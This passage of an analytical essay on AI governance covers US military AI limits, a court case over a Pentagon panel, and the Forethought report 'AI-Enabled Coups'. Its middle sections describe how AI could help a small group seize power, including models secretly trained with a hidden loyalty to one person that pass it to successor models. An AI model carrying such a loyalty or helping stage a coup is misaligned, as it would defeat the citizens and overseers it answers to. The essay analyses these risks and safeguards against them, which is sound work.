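When the Pentagon promises to use AI for any lawful purpose, Congress becomes responsible for most of the limits. If both sides are right that the military should not conduct mass surveillance of Americans, Congress could define the practice and prohibit it by law, including when agencies buy the data. It could do the same for weapons that attack people without human approval. The Pentagon could then no longer remove these limits by changing a policy, and no company would have to demand them in a contract.

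Congress has done little of this so far. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the action against Anthropic "a dangerous misuse" of a tool meant for technology controlled by adversaries. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports would help legislators learn about failures but would not set limits on use.

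Courts can act faster than Congress when someone sues, as a case about a Pentagon advisory panel shows. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend future military technology. Its leaders include Musk, whose company xAI sells AI to the Pentagon, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued because the panel had held no public meetings. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. She has not yet decided whether the panel broke the law. The groups could sue because they knew the panel existed, but they would not know about a secret AGI project.

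### Why rulers have always needed other people

Nobody can rule a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to hold the streets, police to arrest opponents and clerks to collect taxes, and any of them can refuse. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some of their commanders later testified that they had held back from carrying out orders to drag members out. The 190 members who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

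AGI could do much of the work that rulers now need people to do. It could read intercepted messages, plan arrests, write propaganda and run government offices. With enough drones and robots, it could also replace soldiers. Anthropic's two limits concern surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the tools a ruler would most need to govern without the public's cooperation.

Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each is 80% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

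0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

If copies of one AI model run all 20 units, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all 20 obey is about 80%. The 1% figure for human commanders is too low, because each is more likely to obey after seeing others do so. But 20 people still provide many more chances for a refusal than 20 identical machines, which may provide only one.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the model might pass this loyalty on to the successors it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable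 AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

Their second danger, a hidden loyalty, gives the Pentagon good reason to be suspicious of its suppliers. The California case showed that Anthropic could not reach Claude once the department had installed it, but a model with a hidden loyalty would not need later instructions. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Models from the companies that replaced Anthropic are black boxes too. Guarding against hidden loyalties therefore requires inspecting every supplier's models rather than excluding one company.

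### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Independent experts should check models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties. Security should be strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model. The armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also advise governments to avoid a single central AGI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to design any such project to resist coups.

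Using several suppliers would make a coup harder if their models made independent decisions. If a coup needed models from four companies and each was 80% likely to obey, the chance that all four would obey is about 41%. But models trained in similar ways may share the same failures. It is useful that the Pentagon now buys from several developers, but requiring the same lawful-use clause from all of them makes their models more alike in what they will accept.

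A sceptic can reply that a coup of this kind is far away. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and the states have their own governments and National Guard units. An AGI on a server could not defeat them without a large force of robots, which would take years to build and be hard to hide. This is a good argument against fears of a sudden violent takeover, but a weaker one against fears of a president who gradually replaced officials with AI, watched his opponents closely and delayed an election. He would need fewer people to cooperate long before he had a robot army.

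A rule that AI must obey the law would not stop a leader who first changed the law or appointed judges who would approve what he wanted. The AI might also misjudge a real emergency and refuse to defend the country. Training an AGI to overrule its operators whenever it thought they were wrong would make loss of control more likely. It would be safer to train it to decline clearly illegal orders and alert people outside the chain of command, who would decide what to do.

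Giving more companies and agencies access to the most capable models would stop a small group from monopolising them, but it would also give foreign spies more places to steal them from. The people who would have to adopt such safeguards are the ones whose power they would limit. A president may be more willing to accept them before AGI exists, when he does not know whether he or a successor will control it.

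The appeals ruling against Anthropic could discourage developers from adding such safeguards. A model that refused to help stage a coup would not break the Pentagon's standard clause, because a coup is not a lawful use. But a coup's leaders would claim to be acting lawfully, as Yoon did. If developers fear exclusion whenever a model questions an order that officials call lawful, they have a reason to train it to question fewer orders. Congress could remove that reason by requiring military AI to refuse certain orders, such as an order to use force to prevent a vote.

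### States without a frontier developer

Most countries would have no part in these decisions. Even the limits Anthropic defended protect only Americans from mass surveillance, and OpenAI's surveillance terms cover only people in the United States or with American ties. If an American AGI read the messages of a Kenyan or a German, that person would have to rely on their own government to object.

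If private developers controlled AGI, other countries could buy access to it, perhaps from several competing companies, but they would depend on decisions made by foreign executives. Musk says that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He says he did not want to be complicit in a major escalation. Ukraine's elected government could not overrule him and had no comparable service to use instead.

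A government-controlled AGI would make these countries dependent on another state's foreign policy. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, even though Turkish companies made parts for the aircraft. An ally that relied on an American AGI to defend its networks could lose access to it in a similar dispute. Its rivals might also suspect that American officials could read whatever passed through the system.

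Smaller countries can reduce this dependence by running open models on their own computers, where no supplier can switch them off. A foreign developer could have hidden something in the models, so these countries would still need experts to inspect them. The models may also be months behind the best. They would be good enough for much office work and some defence, but perhaps not against an enemy with AGI.

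An allied project would give such countries the most influence if they had something to contribute. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwan has the chip factories, and some Gulf states have money and cheap energy. A country with none of these would have little to bargain with unless it joined others like it. Even the Netherlands and Taiwan might lose much of their leverage once an AGI could help its owner design and make chips at home. They would do better to ask for a vote, or a veto over certain uses, before anyone has built an AGI.
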